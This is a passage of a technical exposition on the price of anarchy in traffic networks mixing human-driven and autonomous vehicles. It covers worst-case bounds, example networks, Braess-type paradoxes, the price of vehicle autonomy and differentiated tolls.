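$$(1+\beta)\,C \le \sum_e c_e f''_e \le C'' + \beta C ,$$

and hence $C \le C''$. Selfish routing of the present traffic has no more total delay than optimal routing of $1+\beta$ times as much. Here $\beta$ may be any size.

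Correa and colleagues proved this for monotone delays, but delays in mixed traffic are not monotone. Lazar and colleagues noticed that the proof works without monotonicity. However, $\beta$ can then be 1 or more, in which case the inequality gives no bound on the price of anarchy.

### A bound from one road at a time

The remaining step is to calculate $\beta$ for the mixed-traffic version of the Bureau of Public Roads formula. Free-flow times cancel in the numerator and only enlarge the denominator, so they are zero in the worst case. A ratio of two sums is never larger than the largest ratio among their terms, so considering one road is enough.

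Take a road where human-driven cars need $k$ times as much space as autonomous ones, in the any-leader model. Let it carry $x$ human-driven and $y$ autonomous vehicles at equilibrium and $x'$ and $y'$ under the other routing. With delays of degree $\sigma$, the fraction for this road is at most

$$\frac{x'+y'}{x+y}\left(1 - \left(\frac{kx'+y'}{kx+y}\right)^{\sigma}\right).$$

The bracket depends on the other routing only through the load $kx'+y'$. For a given load, the factor in front is largest when all the vehicles are autonomous, because more of them fit. So set $x' = 0$. The expression then has its maximum at $y' = (kx+y)(\sigma+1)^{-1/\sigma}$, where it equals

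$$\xi(\sigma)\,\frac{kx+y}{x+y}, \qquad \xi(\sigma) = \sigma(\sigma+1)^{-(\sigma+1)/\sigma}.$$

The remaining fraction is an average of $k$ and 1, weighted by the equilibrium traffic. It is largest, and equal to $k$, when that traffic is all human-driven. Hence $\beta \le k\,\xi(\sigma)$, and

$$\text{price of anarchy} \le \frac{1}{1 - k\,\xi(\sigma)} \qquad \text{if } k\,\xi(\sigma) < 1 .$$

If autonomous vehicles need more space on a road than human-driven vehicles, the two types swap roles in the argument. Lazar and colleagues obtain the same limit of $k\,\xi(\sigma)$ in the autonomous-leader model.

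For straight-line delays, $\xi$ is 1/4, and the bound becomes $4/(4-k)$ for $k$ below 4. Lazar and colleagues had already proved this case in 2017, along with a bound for some straight-line delay functions in which traffic on one road slows traffic on another. For degree 4, $\xi$ is about 0.535, so the bound holds only for $k$ below 1.87. It does not cover cooperative cruise control, for which the projected $k$ is about 2.4.

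The proof also shows that a road makes $\beta$ large when it carries only human-driven cars at equilibrium and only autonomous vehicles in the better routing. In ordinary traffic the planner can change only how many vehicles use a road, but in mixed traffic the planner can also replace them with vehicles that need less room.

### A bound from merging the two flows

For larger $k$, the 2021 paper uses another argument that converts the mixed network into an ordinary one with a single type of vehicle. It takes the equilibrium as given and gives each road a new delay curve that depends only on total flow. The curve shows the delay as vehicles are added to the road, first the type that needs more space, up to its equilibrium flow on that road, and then the other type.

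Suppose a road has delay $3x + y$, where $x$ is the human-driven flow and $y$ is the autonomous flow. If it carries one unit of human-driven and two units of autonomous traffic at equilibrium, its delay is 5. The merged curve rises with slope 3 up to a flow of 1 and with slope 1 after that, so its delay at a flow of 3 is also 5. The delays match in this way on every road, so the total flows at the old equilibrium are also an equilibrium of the merged network, with the same total delay.

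The bound is tighter when the merged curve puts the vehicle type that adds more delay first. In the example, the curve then flattens as flow increases, so it is less steep near equilibrium than an ordinary straight-line delay with the same value there. It contributes 0.15 to $\beta$, compared with the usual 0.25. With the autonomous vehicles first, the slope would be 1 up to a flow of 2 and then 3, and the contribution would be 0.4. The bound is weaker for curves that turn upward more sharply because a planner gains more by taking a few vehicles off the road.

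For degree $\sigma$, the key step is to show that if the flow on a merged road falls from $g$ to $f$, the delay is still at least $(f/g)^\sigma$ times what it was. The published proof of this step has one inequality the wrong way round, but the step is correct because later vehicles on the merged curve never take up more space than earlier ones. It follows that $\beta$ for the merged network is at most $\xi(\sigma)$, the same bound as in ordinary traffic, and that the merged equilibrium has at most $1/(1-\xi(\sigma))$ times the total delay of the merged optimum.

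The last step compares that merged optimum with the real one. Take the real social optimum and read off the total flow on each road. The merged curve gives a delay at that flow which is at most the delay the road would have if every vehicle were of the costlier type. Since no vehicle takes up more than $k$ times the space of another on the same road, that delay is at most $k^\sigma$ times the real one. The merged optimum can only be better than this particular routing. Together the steps give

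$$\text{price of anarchy} \le \frac{k^{\sigma}}{1-\xi(\sigma)},$$

which holds for every finite $k$. For $k=1$ both bounds reduce to the ordinary ones.

### How large the bounds are

Each entry is the argument's upper bound on the ratio in any network with the given degree of asymmetry. The last two columns give the bicriteria factor $1 + k\,\xi(\sigma)$.

| $k$ | One road at a time, degree 1 | Merged flows, degree 1 | One road at a time, degree 4 | Merged flows, degree 4 | Bicriteria, degree 1 | Bicriteria, degree 4 |
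|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.15 | 2.15 | 1.25 | 1.53 |
| 1.5 | 1.60 | 2.00 | 5.06 | 10.9 | 1.38 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.67 | none | 34.4 | 1.50 | 2.07 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 4.00 | none | 174 | 1.75 | 2.60 |
| 4 | none | 5.33 | none | 551 | 2.00 | 3.14 |

For straight-line delays, the smaller of the two bounds is $4/(4-k)$ up to $k=3$ and the merged bound, $4k/3$, beyond that. For delays of degree 4, the merged bound becomes the smaller one at a $k$ of about 1.78.

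At degree 4, the bound is 34 for $k=2$ and 71 for the projected $k=2.4$. Delay at this degree rises with the fourth power of the load, so if each vehicle needs twice the space, the part of the delay due to congestion is 16 times as long. The bound multiplies this by a further 2.15. Because $k$ is the largest ratio on any road, a single road with a ratio of 4 raises the bound to 551 even if the ratio on every other road is 1.

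The bicriteria bound is much smaller. At $k=3$ and degree 4, the total delay of selfish routing is at most that of optimally routing about 2.6 times as much traffic of each type. When the delay function is steep, a modest difference in volume can correspond to a large ratio of delays.

### Networks that reach the bounds

An upper bound can be large because traffic can really be that bad or because the proof is wasteful. Lazar and colleagues test this with two parallel roads whose delays are

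$$(kx+y)^\sigma \quad\text{and}\quad (x+ky)^\sigma .$$

One unit of human-driven traffic and one unit of autonomous traffic have to cross. Autonomous vehicles need less space on the first road, which could be a motorway, and more on the second, perhaps a city street.

If the human drivers use the first road and the autonomous vehicles use the other, each road has delay $k^\sigma$, nobody can gain by switching, and the total is $2k^\sigma$. If the two groups swap roads, both delays are 1 and the total is 2, the lowest possible. The ratio of the totals is $k^\sigma$. It is the same in both capacity models because neither routing mixes the two groups on a road. Kapoor and Shin used the same pair of straight-line delays a few years earlier.

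The merged bound is larger than $k^\sigma$ only by the factor $1/(1-\xi(\sigma))$, which does not depend on $k$. The growth with $k^\sigma$ is therefore a property of these networks that no better proof can remove.

The other bound, $1/(1-k\,\xi(\sigma))$, is exact when $k = (\sigma+1)^{1/\sigma}$. At that $k$, it and $k^\sigma$ both equal $\sigma+1$, so the worst possible ratio is $\sigma+1$. This gives 2 for straight-line delays, where $k=2$, and 5 for degree 4, where $k \approx 1.5$. At degree 4, the price of anarchy thus rises from 2.15 when both types need the same amount of road to 5 when one needs about 1.5 times as much as the other.

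The next table compares the better upper bound with the ratios that known networks reach. "One-sided" refers to a straight-line example by Lazar and colleagues in which autonomous vehicles need less space on every road that can become congested.

| $k$ | Upper bound, degree 1 | Two-sided example, degree 1 | One-sided example, degree 1 | Upper bound, degree 4 | Two-sided example, degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
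| 1 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 2.15 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.60 | 1.50 | 1.43 | 5.06 | 5.06 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 34.4 | 16 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 1.67 | 174 | 81 |
| 4 | 5.33 | 4.00 | 1.80 | 551 | 256 |

At $k=1$ the two-sided example has no inefficiency, but Pigou's network reaches the bound.

The two-sided network also shows why the one-road-at-a-time method cannot go further. With straight-line delays, a planner on this network could route $\sqrt{k}$ times as much traffic with the same total delay as selfish routing, which is twice as much at $k=4$. If $\beta$ were below 1, the planner would reach that total with less than twice the traffic. So $\beta$ is at least 1 at $k=4$, and calculating it more carefully would not produce a bound on the price of anarchy. The same network shows that the bicriteria factor of $1 + k/4$ is exact at $k=4$.

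Two features of this example make it a poor guide to real roads. The bad routing is only one of many equilibria. Any routing with one unit of traffic on each road gives equal delays, and those delays are

$$\bigl(1 + (k-1)x\bigr)^\sigma,$$

where $x$ is the human-driven flow on the first road. It can be anything from 0 to 1, and at $x=0$ the equilibrium is the social optimum itself. The price of anarchy counts the worst case by definition. Nothing in the model makes that end of the range more likely than the other, and if one driver of each type changed places with the other, everybody's delay would fall and the result would still be an equilibrium.

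The roads also have no free-flow time. Suppose instead that both have the standard Bureau of Public Roads coefficients, with delay $1 + 0.15$ times the fourth power of the load, and that there is just enough traffic to fill them to capacity in the best routing. At $k=2$ the best delay is 1.15 and the worst equilibrium delay is 3.4, a ratio of about 3, compared with 16 for the pure fourth power. With half as much traffic, the ratio is 1.14. The theorems cover all coefficients, including those that make the free-flow time zero, and the very large ratios come from those cases.

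### When autonomous vehicles never need more room

The worst examples need a road on which autonomous vehicles take up more space than human-driven ones. Some cautious vehicles on slow streets may do so, but the usual expectation is that automation saves space or at least costs none. For networks with this one-sided asymmetry, Lazar and colleagues have no better upper bound than the general one. Their best example, a two-road network, has a ratio of

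$$1 + \frac{k}{2\sqrt{k}+1},$$

which grows only with the square root of $k$. At $k=4$ the true limit for straight-line delays could therefore be anywhere between 1.80 and 5.33.

A variant of the two-sided network narrows this gap slightly by raising the lower bound. The first road has delay $4x + y$ and the second has delay $2.4(x+y)$, so the two types of vehicle need equal space on the second road. The traffic consists of one unit of autonomous vehicles and 0.6 units of human drivers. With the human drivers on the first road and the autonomous vehicles on the second, both delays are 2.4 and the total delay is $2.4 \times 1.6 = 3.84$. If the two types swap roads, the autonomous vehicles have delay 1 and the human drivers 1.44, for a total of about 1.86. The ratio is 2.06, which is higher than 1.80.

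With suitable constants, networks of this form reach a ratio of 1.76 at $k=3$, and the ratio grows with $k^{2/3}$ for large $k$. At degree 4 they reach about 4 at $k=2$, far below the upper bound of 34. As in the two-sided network, the high ratio depends on traffic settling into a bad equilibrium. In the example with $k=4$, the best equilibrium puts all the autonomous vehicles and a few human drivers on the first road, for a total of 2.04.

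These cases cannot occur under uniform asymmetry, where $k$ is the same on every road, and a short argument then gives a much smaller upper bound for straight-line delays. The argument assumes the any-leader model. Let $L_e = kx_e + y_e$ be the load on road $e$ and $F_e = x_e + y_e$ the number of vehicles, so that the delay is $c_e = a_e L_e + b_e$. Primes mark values at the social optimum.

As Mehr and Horowitz showed, the equilibrium is also an equilibrium of an ordinary network in which the loads are the traffic. The 4/3 bound therefore applies to delays weighted by load:

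$$\sum_e c_e L_e \le \tfrac43 \sum_e c'_e L'_e \le \tfrac{4k}{3}\, C',$$

where the last step uses the fact that the load is never more than $k$ times the number of vehicles. Now freeze the delays as before, and use $L_e F'_e \le F_e'^2 + \tfrac14 L_e^2$, the inequality from the short proof for ordinary traffic:

$$C \le \sum_e (a_e L_e + b_e) F'_e \le \sum_e (a_e F'_e + b_e) F'_e + \tfrac14 \sum_e a_e L_e^2 \le C' + \tfrac{k}{3}\, C' .$$

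The price of anarchy is thus at most $1 + k/3$. For $k$ above 3, splitting the product $L_e F'_e$ in other proportions lowers this bound to $2\sqrt{k/3}$.

The one-sided example of Lazar and colleagues has uniform asymmetry, since its other road never becomes congested. The largest possible price of anarchy for networks with uniform asymmetry is therefore between 1.52 and 1.67 at $k=2$, between 1.67 and 2 at $k=3$, and between 1.80 and 2.31 at $k=4$. It grows as the square root of $k$, as in the example.

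Kapoor and Shin found the same rate in a related setting with atomic players, where each type of traffic belongs to one player who must send all of it along a single route. With two such players, and delays that grow linearly with traffic and differ between roads only in their free-flow times, the ratio is at most $\sqrt{k}+2$, and an example reaches $(\sqrt{k}+2)/3$. This condition on delays is stricter than uniform asymmetry, because congestion also has to build up equally fast on every road.

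The mathematics suggests that much of the inefficiency comes from differences between roads in how much space automation saves. If it saved the same proportion everywhere, the limit for straight-line delays would be modest at any realistic $k$. The $1+k/3$ bound does not cover networks that mix motorways and city streets, where the saving varies, or steeper delay functions, where the one-sided gap is widest.

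### More than two types of vehicle, and later work

Lazar and Pedarsani (2021), in *The Role of Differentiation in Tolling of Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy*, extended the straight-line bounds to any number of vehicle types, which allows for trucks, buses and automated cars with different systems. They define $k$ as the largest ratio between the effects of any two types on the delay of the same road. The bounds are still $4/(4-k)$ up to $k=3$ and $4k/3$ beyond, regardless of the number of types.

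The bounds depend on which vehicle types are present, because $k$ is now the ratio between the space needed by the two most different types. If a truck needs twice the space of a human-driven car and an automated car needs half, then $k$ is 4 and the bound is 5.33, although each type differs from the human-driven car only by a factor of two. The bound is the same however few trucks there are.

For straight-line delays with any number of types, Kapoor and Shin had earlier proved a bound of twice the ratio of the largest coefficient in the delay functions to the smallest. This ratio compares coefficients on different roads as well as on the same road, so it can be much larger than $k$. Even when the ratio equals $k$, the bound is weaker than Lazar and Pedarsani's. At $k=2$, for example, it is 4 and theirs is 2. Kapoor and Shin's general bound for steeper delay functions also grows with the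 number of types.

Later papers quote the bounds for selfish routing and do not tighten them. Lazar and Pedarsani note that their bounds have not been proved exact for every $k$. Kolarich and Mehr (2022), in *Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks*, assume that autonomous vehicles need no more space than human-driven ones on any road, which is the one-sided case. For selfish routing they still use the general bound, in the form $4\mu/(4\mu-1)$ with $\mu = 1/k$, which does not apply when $\mu$ is 1/4 or less. Their own bound is for traffic in which a planner routes the autonomous cars.

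*Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* gives conditions under which adding autonomous vehicles that act for the common good lowers total delay, raises it or leaves it unchanged. Unlike a worst-case bound, these conditions can help determine the effect on a particular network, but they don't establish the largest possible price of anarchy.

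## Small networks where the ratio or the delay rises

*Pricing Traffic Networks with Mixed Vehicle Autonomy* (2019) separates two effects of autonomous vehicles. They lower the best possible delay, which leaves selfish traffic further from it, and they can also increase the delay at equilibrium. Only the second effect makes trips longer. Networks of two to five roads are enough to show each effect separately.

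### A higher ratio with nobody worse off

In the one-sided example of Lazar and colleagues, half a unit of human-driven traffic and one unit of autonomous traffic travel on two parallel roads. The upper road always takes 1 unit of time. For $k=4$, the lower road takes $(4x+y)/3$, where $x$ is the human-driven flow on it and $y$ the autonomous flow.

If everybody takes the lower road, its delay is $(4 \times 0.5 + 1)/3 = 1$. Nobody gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium, with a total delay of 1.5. A planner would send the human drivers to the upper road, where their delay is still 1, and leave the lower road to the autonomous vehicles, whose delay falls to 1/3. The total is then $0.5 + 0.333 = 0.833$, and the price of anarchy is 1.80.

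Now suppose that people drive all 1.5 units. The delay on the lower road is $4x/3$, so drivers join it until it carries 0.75 units and its delay reaches 1. The other 0.75 units use the upper road, and the total delay is again 1.5. The planner would put only 0.375 units on the lower road, halving its delay and lowering the total to 1.3125. The price of anarchy is 1.14.

Replacing two thirds of the human drivers with autonomous vehicles therefore does not change any journey time. The autonomous vehicles free up space on the lower road, but drivers from the upper road move into it until both roads take equally long again. The lower road ends up with twice as many vehicles and the same delay. The ratio rises only because the planner's best total falls by more than a third.

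The planner could also use the freed space to carry more traffic. With the two types separated, 1.5 times as much traffic of each type would have a total delay of $0.75 + 1.5^2/3 = 1.5$, the same as the selfish total. With only human drivers, the planner could route 1.125 times as much traffic with the same total delay.

The ratio does not keep rising with the autonomous share. These are the totals on the same two roads as autonomous vehicles replace more and more of the 1.5 units:

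| Autonomous share | Selfish total | Best total | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.50 | 1.31 | 1.14 |
| 20% | 1.50 | 1.18 | 1.27 |
| 40% | 1.50 | 1.02 | 1.47 |
| 67% | 1.50 | 0.83 | 1.80 |
| 80% | 1.20 | 0.78 | 1.54 |
| 100% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

When at most two thirds of the vehicles are autonomous, the lower road cannot carry everybody in less time than the upper road, so selfish drivers keep filling it and gain nothing. Above that share it can, and further automation shortens every journey. When all the vehicles are autonomous, the planner would also send everybody along the lower road, so the inefficiency disappears.

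To get the formula for any $k$, let one unit of autonomous and $u$ units of human-driven traffic cross, and give the lower road the delay $(kx+y)/(ku+1)$. This makes the delay exactly 1 when everybody uses it, so the selfish total is $1+u$. With the human drivers on the upper road, the total is $u + 1/(ku+1)$. The ratio is

$$\frac{1+u}{u + \frac{1}{ku+1}} = 1 + \frac{ku}{ku^2+u+1} = 1 + \frac{k}{ku + 1 + 1/u}.$$

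It is largest when $ku + 1/u$ is smallest, which happens at $u = 1/\sqrt{k}$. The result is the ratio that Lazar and colleagues give,

$$1 + \frac{k}{2\sqrt{k}+1}.$$

Lazar and colleagues had used a less damaging mix in their 2017 conference paper. At $k=4$, that mix has 0.75 units of human drivers for each unit of autonomous vehicles, and they got a ratio of 1.75.

If people drove all the vehicles on the same roads, the ratio would be $4\sqrt{k}/(4\sqrt{k}-1)$. Both formulas give 4/3 at $k=1$, where the network is Pigou's. At $k=2.4$, the value projected for cooperative cruise control, the ratio is 1.59 with mixed traffic and 1.19 with only human drivers.

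Free-flow time lowers these ratios too. Suppose everybody first drives a stretch of road that always takes 1, before the two roads divide. At $k=4$ this adds 1.5 to every total, and the price of anarchy drops from 1.80 to 1.29 with mixed traffic and from 1.14 to 1.07 with human drivers only.

### Braess's paradox

Selfish delay itself can also rise when a road gets better, as in Braess's paradox, where drivers crowd onto a new short cut and everyone's journey gets longer. Some cities have seen something like the reverse. For example, traffic around the centre of Seoul sped up after the city removed the Cheonggye Expressway. Such cases are not clean tests of the paradox, because it assumes a fixed number of trips, and some car trips tend to disappear when a road closes.

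Suppose 6 units of traffic travel from A to D, through either B or C. The roads from A to B and from C to D are short but congest easily, with delay $10f$ at flow $f$. The roads from B to D and from A to C are long but congest little, with delay $50+f$. With only these roads, half the traffic goes through B and half through C, so each journey takes $30 + 53 = 83$ and the total delay is 498.

Now open a connecting road from B to C with delay $10 + sf$, where $s$ determines how quickly it fills up. The first driver to use it goes from A to B to C to D in $30 + 10 + 30 = 70$, a saving of 13, so others follow. If $z$ units use it, each of the two congested roads carries $3 + z/2$ and each of the roomy ones $3 - z/2$. The journey times are then

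$$\text{direct routes: } 83 + 4.5z, \qquad \text{with the connecting road: } 70 + (10+s)z .$$

Every driver who takes the connecting road makes the direct routes slower too, because the driver now uses both congested roads instead of one. The times become equal at $z = 13/(5.5+s)$, and everybody's journey takes

$$83 + \frac{58.5}{5.5+s}.$$

This is more than 83 for every $s$, and it increases as $s$ decreases. A poor connecting road does little harm because few drivers choose it.

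Shorter headways reduce $s$. Suppose the connecting road has delay $10 + 2h + a$, where $h$ is the human-driven flow and $a$ the autonomous flow, and that headways don't affect delay on the other four roads. With human drivers only, $s=2$, the journey takes 90.8 and the total is 544.8. With autonomous vehicles only, $s=1$, the journey takes 92 and the total is 552. The planner would leave the connecting road empty in both cases, so the best total stays at 498. The price of anarchy rises from 1.094 to 1.108, this time entirely because journeys take longer.

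At shares in between, the total depends on which vehicles happen to use the connecting road. If human drivers use it, the total is 544.8, the same as with no autonomous vehicles. If autonomous vehicles use it, the total rises by 3.6 per unit of autonomous vehicles until it reaches 552 at 2 units, a third of the traffic. With a tenth of the vehicles autonomous, the total is between 544.8 and 547.0. No autonomous share gives a total below 544.8 in this network.

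Mehr and Horowitz use the same network and report a much larger rise, from 504.3 with only human drivers to 518.6 when a tenth of the vehicles are autonomous. The road capacities printed in their preprint give the 544.8 above instead. Their totals match exactly if the delay on the connecting road is $10 + 50h + a$, so the preprint probably misprints a capacity of 0.02 as 0.5. With that capacity, an autonomous vehicle takes up a fiftieth of the space of a human-driven one on that road, while the plausible range for $k$ goes up to only about 4. The 518.6 is also the worst case, and the total stays at 504.3 if the autonomous vehicles avoid the connecting road.

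### When every road gains

Total delay can rise even when autonomous vehicles save space on every road rather than just one. Mehr and Horowitz changed their example so that the saving is about a tenth on the four outer roads and far more on the connecting one. In their calculation, total delay is still higher with only autonomous vehicles than with only human drivers. Delay in the worst equilibrium rises as soon as autonomous vehicles appear, while delay in the best one falls at first and then jumps above its starting level.

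The same reversal occurs when the connecting road has a realistic delay. Let that delay be $10 + 4h + a$, and let autonomous vehicles lower the coefficient on the congested roads from 10 to 9 and on the roomy roads from 1 to $1/1.1$. The total equilibrium delay rises from 534.9 with only human drivers to 542.5 with only autonomous vehicles. The best total falls from 498 to 478.4, because the planner uses only the outer roads, where autonomous vehicles reduce delay. Both changes raise the price of anarchy, from 1.07 to 1.13.

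Whether the total rises depends on how much the connecting road gains. If its $k$ is below about 2.4, the improvement on the outer roads outweighs the extra traffic that the connecting road attracts, and the total is lower with autonomous vehicles only than with human drivers only. At $k=4$ the total rises by only 1.4 per cent.

Igal Milchtaich proved that, for ordinary traffic with one origin and one destination, Braess's paradox cannot occur in networks built by joining roads end to end and side by side. Braess's network cannot be built this way because of the road connecting B to C.

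On parallel roads, autonomous vehicles that never need more room than human-driven ones cannot raise the common travel time above its level with human drivers only, even if the room they save differs from road to road. If they did, every road used before would have a longer delay and so would be fuller. Since no vehicle takes up more room than a human-driven car, each of these roads would also carry more vehicles than before. Together they would carry more vehicles than there are, which is impossible.

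### One origin, one destination and a uniform saving

Mehr and Horowitz proved that, on any layout, increasing the autonomous share never increases total delay at equilibrium if all traffic has the same origin and destination, $k$ is the same on every road, and autonomous vehicles can follow any vehicle closely.

With each autonomous vehicle again counted as $1/k$ of a human-driven one, a network where a fraction $\alpha$ of $r$ vehicles is autonomous has the same delays as it would with

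$$q = r\left(1 - \alpha + \frac{\alpha}{k}\right)$$

human-driven cars and nothing else. Let $t(q)$ be the travel time at equilibrium when $q$ human-driven cars make the journey. All $r$ real vehicles take this long, so the total delay is $r\,t(q)$. As $\alpha$ rises, $q$ falls. It only remains to know that less traffic never makes the journey longer, for which Mehr and Horowitz rely on a result of Michael Hall from 1978.

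That result has a short proof. Compare two amounts of ordinary traffic, $q$ and $q'$, with equilibrium flows $f_e$ and $f'_e$, delays $c_e$ and $c'_e$, and travel times $t$ and $t'$. The first flows cost $tq$ at their own delays. At the other delays they cost at least $t'q$, because no route is then faster than $t'$. The same holds with the roles exchanged. Multiplying out the monotonicity condition, which ordinary traffic satisfies, gives

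$$0 \le \sum_e (c'_e - c_e)(f'_e - f_e) \le (t'-t)(q'-q).$$

If $q'$ is larger than $q$, then $t'$ cannot be smaller than $t$.

The two parallel roads with $k=4$ fit the theorem because the upper road never becomes congested, so the shorter headways there have no effect. Their total delay under selfish routing stays at 1.5 and then falls to 0.75. Braess's network with an improved connecting road does not fit the theorem, because $k$ is 2 on that road and 1 on the others.

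Suppose instead that autonomous vehicles take up half as much space as human-driven ones on all five roads, with $s=2$ for human drivers on the connecting road as before. With autonomous vehicles only, everybody uses the connecting road, the journey takes 76 and the total drops from 544.8 to 456. The price of anarchy rises from 1.09 to 1.18 because the best total drops further, from 498 to about 388. A uniform saving in space therefore prevents longer journeys, but the price of anarchy can still rise.

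Uneven savings do not always raise delay. In the five-road network where Mehr and Horowitz found that total delay differs between equilibria, $k$ ranges from 1 to 4, yet both the lowest and the highest equilibrium totals fall as the autonomous share grows.

The proof does not cover the autonomous-leader model, which has no fixed exchange rate between the two types.

### Several origins and destinations

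When traffic has several origins and destinations, the guarantee fails even if $k$ is the same everywhere. Mehr and Horowitz show this on a three-road network that Caroline Fisk introduced in 1979 to illustrate a paradox in ordinary traffic. In her paradox, fewer trips between one pair of places can lengthen other trips and raise the total travel time.

Three roads run from A to B, from B to C and from A directly to C. The first two have delay $f$, and the direct road has delay $90+f$. Seventeen units of traffic go from A to B, 90 go from B to C, and 20 go from A to C, either directly or through B.

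With human drivers only, one of the 20 units from A to C goes through B. The road from A to B then carries 18 units and the road from B to C carries 91, so the journey through B takes 109, the same as the direct road, which carries the other 19 units. If all the vehicles that travel from A to B are instead autonomous and take up a quarter of the space, traffic on the road from A to B moves faster, so more of the travellers from A to C go through B and crowd the road from B to C.

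| Journey | Units of traffic | Time, human drivers only | Time, A–B vehicles autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 17 | 18 | 9.5 |
| B to C | 90 | 91 | 95.25 |
| A to C | 20 | 109 | 104.75 |
| Total delay | | 10,676 | 10,829 |

Total delay rises by 1.4 per cent. The travellers from A to C gain as well, although Mehr and Horowitz write that the delays of the other travellers go up. Only the 90 units of travellers from B to C lose. The rise is proportional to the share of autonomous vehicles between A and B, so even the first one increases total delay.

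Mehr and Horowitz suggest that total delay could rise if people in a rich neighbourhood buy autonomous cars first, even though their own trips would get faster. This would happen only if the early buyers free space on a road that leads other drivers onto a busy one.

The inequality behind Hall's result helps to locate the problem. With several pairs of places, each pair $w$ has its own travel time $t_w$ and its own amount of traffic $q_w$, counted in human-driven cars, and the inequality becomes

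$$\sum_w (t'_w - t_w)(q'_w - q_w) \ge 0 .$$

If the autonomous share rises for only one pair, only that pair's $q_w$ changes, and its travel time cannot rise. That is why the travellers from A to B gain in the example. The inequality does not constrain the travel times of the other pairs.

If instead every pair has the same autonomous share, all the $q_w$ shrink by the same proportion. The inequality then implies that the total delay, $\sum_w r_w t_w$, where $r_w$ is the real number of vehicles, cannot rise. Under a uniform saving, total delay can therefore rise only if the autonomous share differs between pairs.

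Spreading autonomous vehicles evenly across journeys can still slow some people down. If a fifth of the vehicles on every journey in the three-road network are autonomous, with $k=4$ on every road, the total falls from 10,676 to about 9,736. But the journey from A to B takes longer, 19.8 instead of 18, because some travellers who would otherwise have used the direct road from A to C now go through B, where traffic to C is faster.

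### The price of vehicle autonomy

Mehr and Horowitz measure how much autonomous vehicles can raise total delay with the price of vehicle autonomy. This is the total delay at equilibrium with some vehicles autonomous divided by the total delay at equilibrium with none, at the autonomous shares that make the ratio largest. Both delays are at equilibrium, so a lower optimal delay does not affect the ratio. On the two parallel roads with $k=4$, the price of anarchy reaches 1.80, while the price of vehicle autonomy is 1.

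For networks with uniform asymmetry, the price of vehicle autonomy is provably at most 4/3 if the delay functions are straight lines, and at most 2.15 if they are polynomials of degree 4 or less. These bounds do not depend on $k$, the network's layout, or how the autonomous vehicles are divided among journeys.

The proof reuses the method of Correa and colleagues for ordinary traffic. Let $f_e$ be the flow on road $e$ when everybody is a human driver, and $C_0$ the total delay. After some vehicles become autonomous, let $L_e$ be the load on the road, counted in human-driven cars, $d_e$ the delay and $C$ the total. At the new delays, all travellers are on a fastest route, so going back to their old routes would not lower the total:

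$$C \le \sum_e d_e f_e .$$

The general inequality of Correa and colleagues replaces the new delays on the right with the old ones, at the price of an error term:

$$\sum_e d_e f_e \le C_0 + \beta \sum_e d_e L_e ,$$

where $\beta$ is the same as in the bounds for ordinary traffic. A road's load is never more than its number of vehicles, so the last sum is at most $C$. Hence $C \le C_0 + \beta C$, or $C \le C_0/(1-\beta)$.

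Mehr and Horowitz leave open whether any network reaches these limits. Their three-road example reaches 1.014, but other demands and delays give a higher ratio. Let 3 units travel from A to B, 12 from B to C and 2 from A to C, on roads with delays $2f$, $f$ and a constant 18. The total delay is 198 with human drivers only. If the vehicles from A to B become autonomous, it rises by 6.8 per cent to 211.5 at $k=4$, and it approaches 216, a rise of 9 per cent, as the space they need approaches zero. For straight-line delays, the true limit under uniform asymmetry is therefore between 1.09 and 1.33.

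The proof fails if the saving differs from road to road, because an autonomous vehicle then no longer counts as the same fraction of a human-driven one everywhere. *Optimal Tolling for Heterogeneous Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (Lazar, Coogan and Pedarsani, 2019) covers this case with a merged bound on the price of anarchy, $k^\sigma/(1-\xi(\sigma))$. If autonomous vehicles never need more room than human-driven ones, the best routing of mixed traffic is at least as good as the best routing of human drivers, which is at least as good as their selfish routing. The same expression is therefore also an upper bound on the price of vehicle autonomy.

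The argument works with any bound on the price of anarchy, so the smaller of the two proved bounds applies. At $k=2$, that bound is 2 for straight-line delays and 34 for degree-4 delays.

These bounds are probably far too high, because the proof assumes both that the mixed traffic is as inefficient as mixed traffic can be and that the human drivers were routed perfectly beforehand. The same steps give much lower bounds when all vehicles are autonomous. There is then only one type of vehicle, so the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 for straight-line delays and 2.15 for delays of degree 4. The price of vehicle autonomy has the same limits, however uneven the savings are.

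In Braess's network, replacing all human drivers with autonomous vehicles can lengthen journeys by a factor as close to 4/3 as one likes. Suppose one unit of traffic crosses the network, the two congested roads each have a delay equal to their total flow $f$, and the two roomy roads each have a constant delay of 1. If the connecting road is so cramped that human drivers hardly use it, but autonomous vehicles cross it in almost no time, the replacement lengthens everyone's journey from about 3/2 to about 2. This requires a very large $k$. If the connecting road instead has delay $h + a/4$, so that $k=4$, the journey lengthens by 10 per cent, from 1.67 to 1.83.

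Lazar and colleagues have to assume that autonomous vehicles never take up more room than human-driven ones, because otherwise the best routing of mixed traffic can be worse than the best routing of human drivers alone. Without this assumption, delay can also rise on two parallel roads. On the two-sided pair with delays $4x+y$ and $x+4y$, two units of human drivers have a total delay of 3.2. If one of those units becomes autonomous, the total is 2 at the best equilibrium and 8 at the worst.

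## Tolls and planned routing of autonomous vehicles

On the two-sided pair of roads, the total delay is 8 or 2 depending only on which vehicles take which road. Getting the human-driven and autonomous vehicles to swap roads would reduce it from 8 to 2. A road authority can try to do this with tolls, which change the route a selfish driver prefers. Alternatively, a planner can route the autonomous vehicles directly and let the human drivers react.

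The papers on tolls measure them in time, so a toll of 1/3 deters drivers from a road as much as 1/3 unit of extra delay would. They assume that everyone trades money for time at the same rate. They exclude tolls from total delay because the money goes back to the public.

### Tolls that differ by vehicle type

Lazar and Pedarsani prove that differentiated tolls can bring the price of anarchy down to 1 on any network with straight-line delays. Let road $e$ have the delay

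$$c_e = b_e + p_e x_e + q_e y_e ,$$

where $x_e$ is the human-driven flow, $y_e$ the autonomous flow and $F_e = x_e + y_e$. Stars mark values at the social optimum. The toll on the road is $p_e F^*_e$ for a human-driven car and $q_e F^*_e$ for an autonomous one. This is the delay that one more vehicle of that type would add, at the optimum, to the journeys of everybody else on the road.

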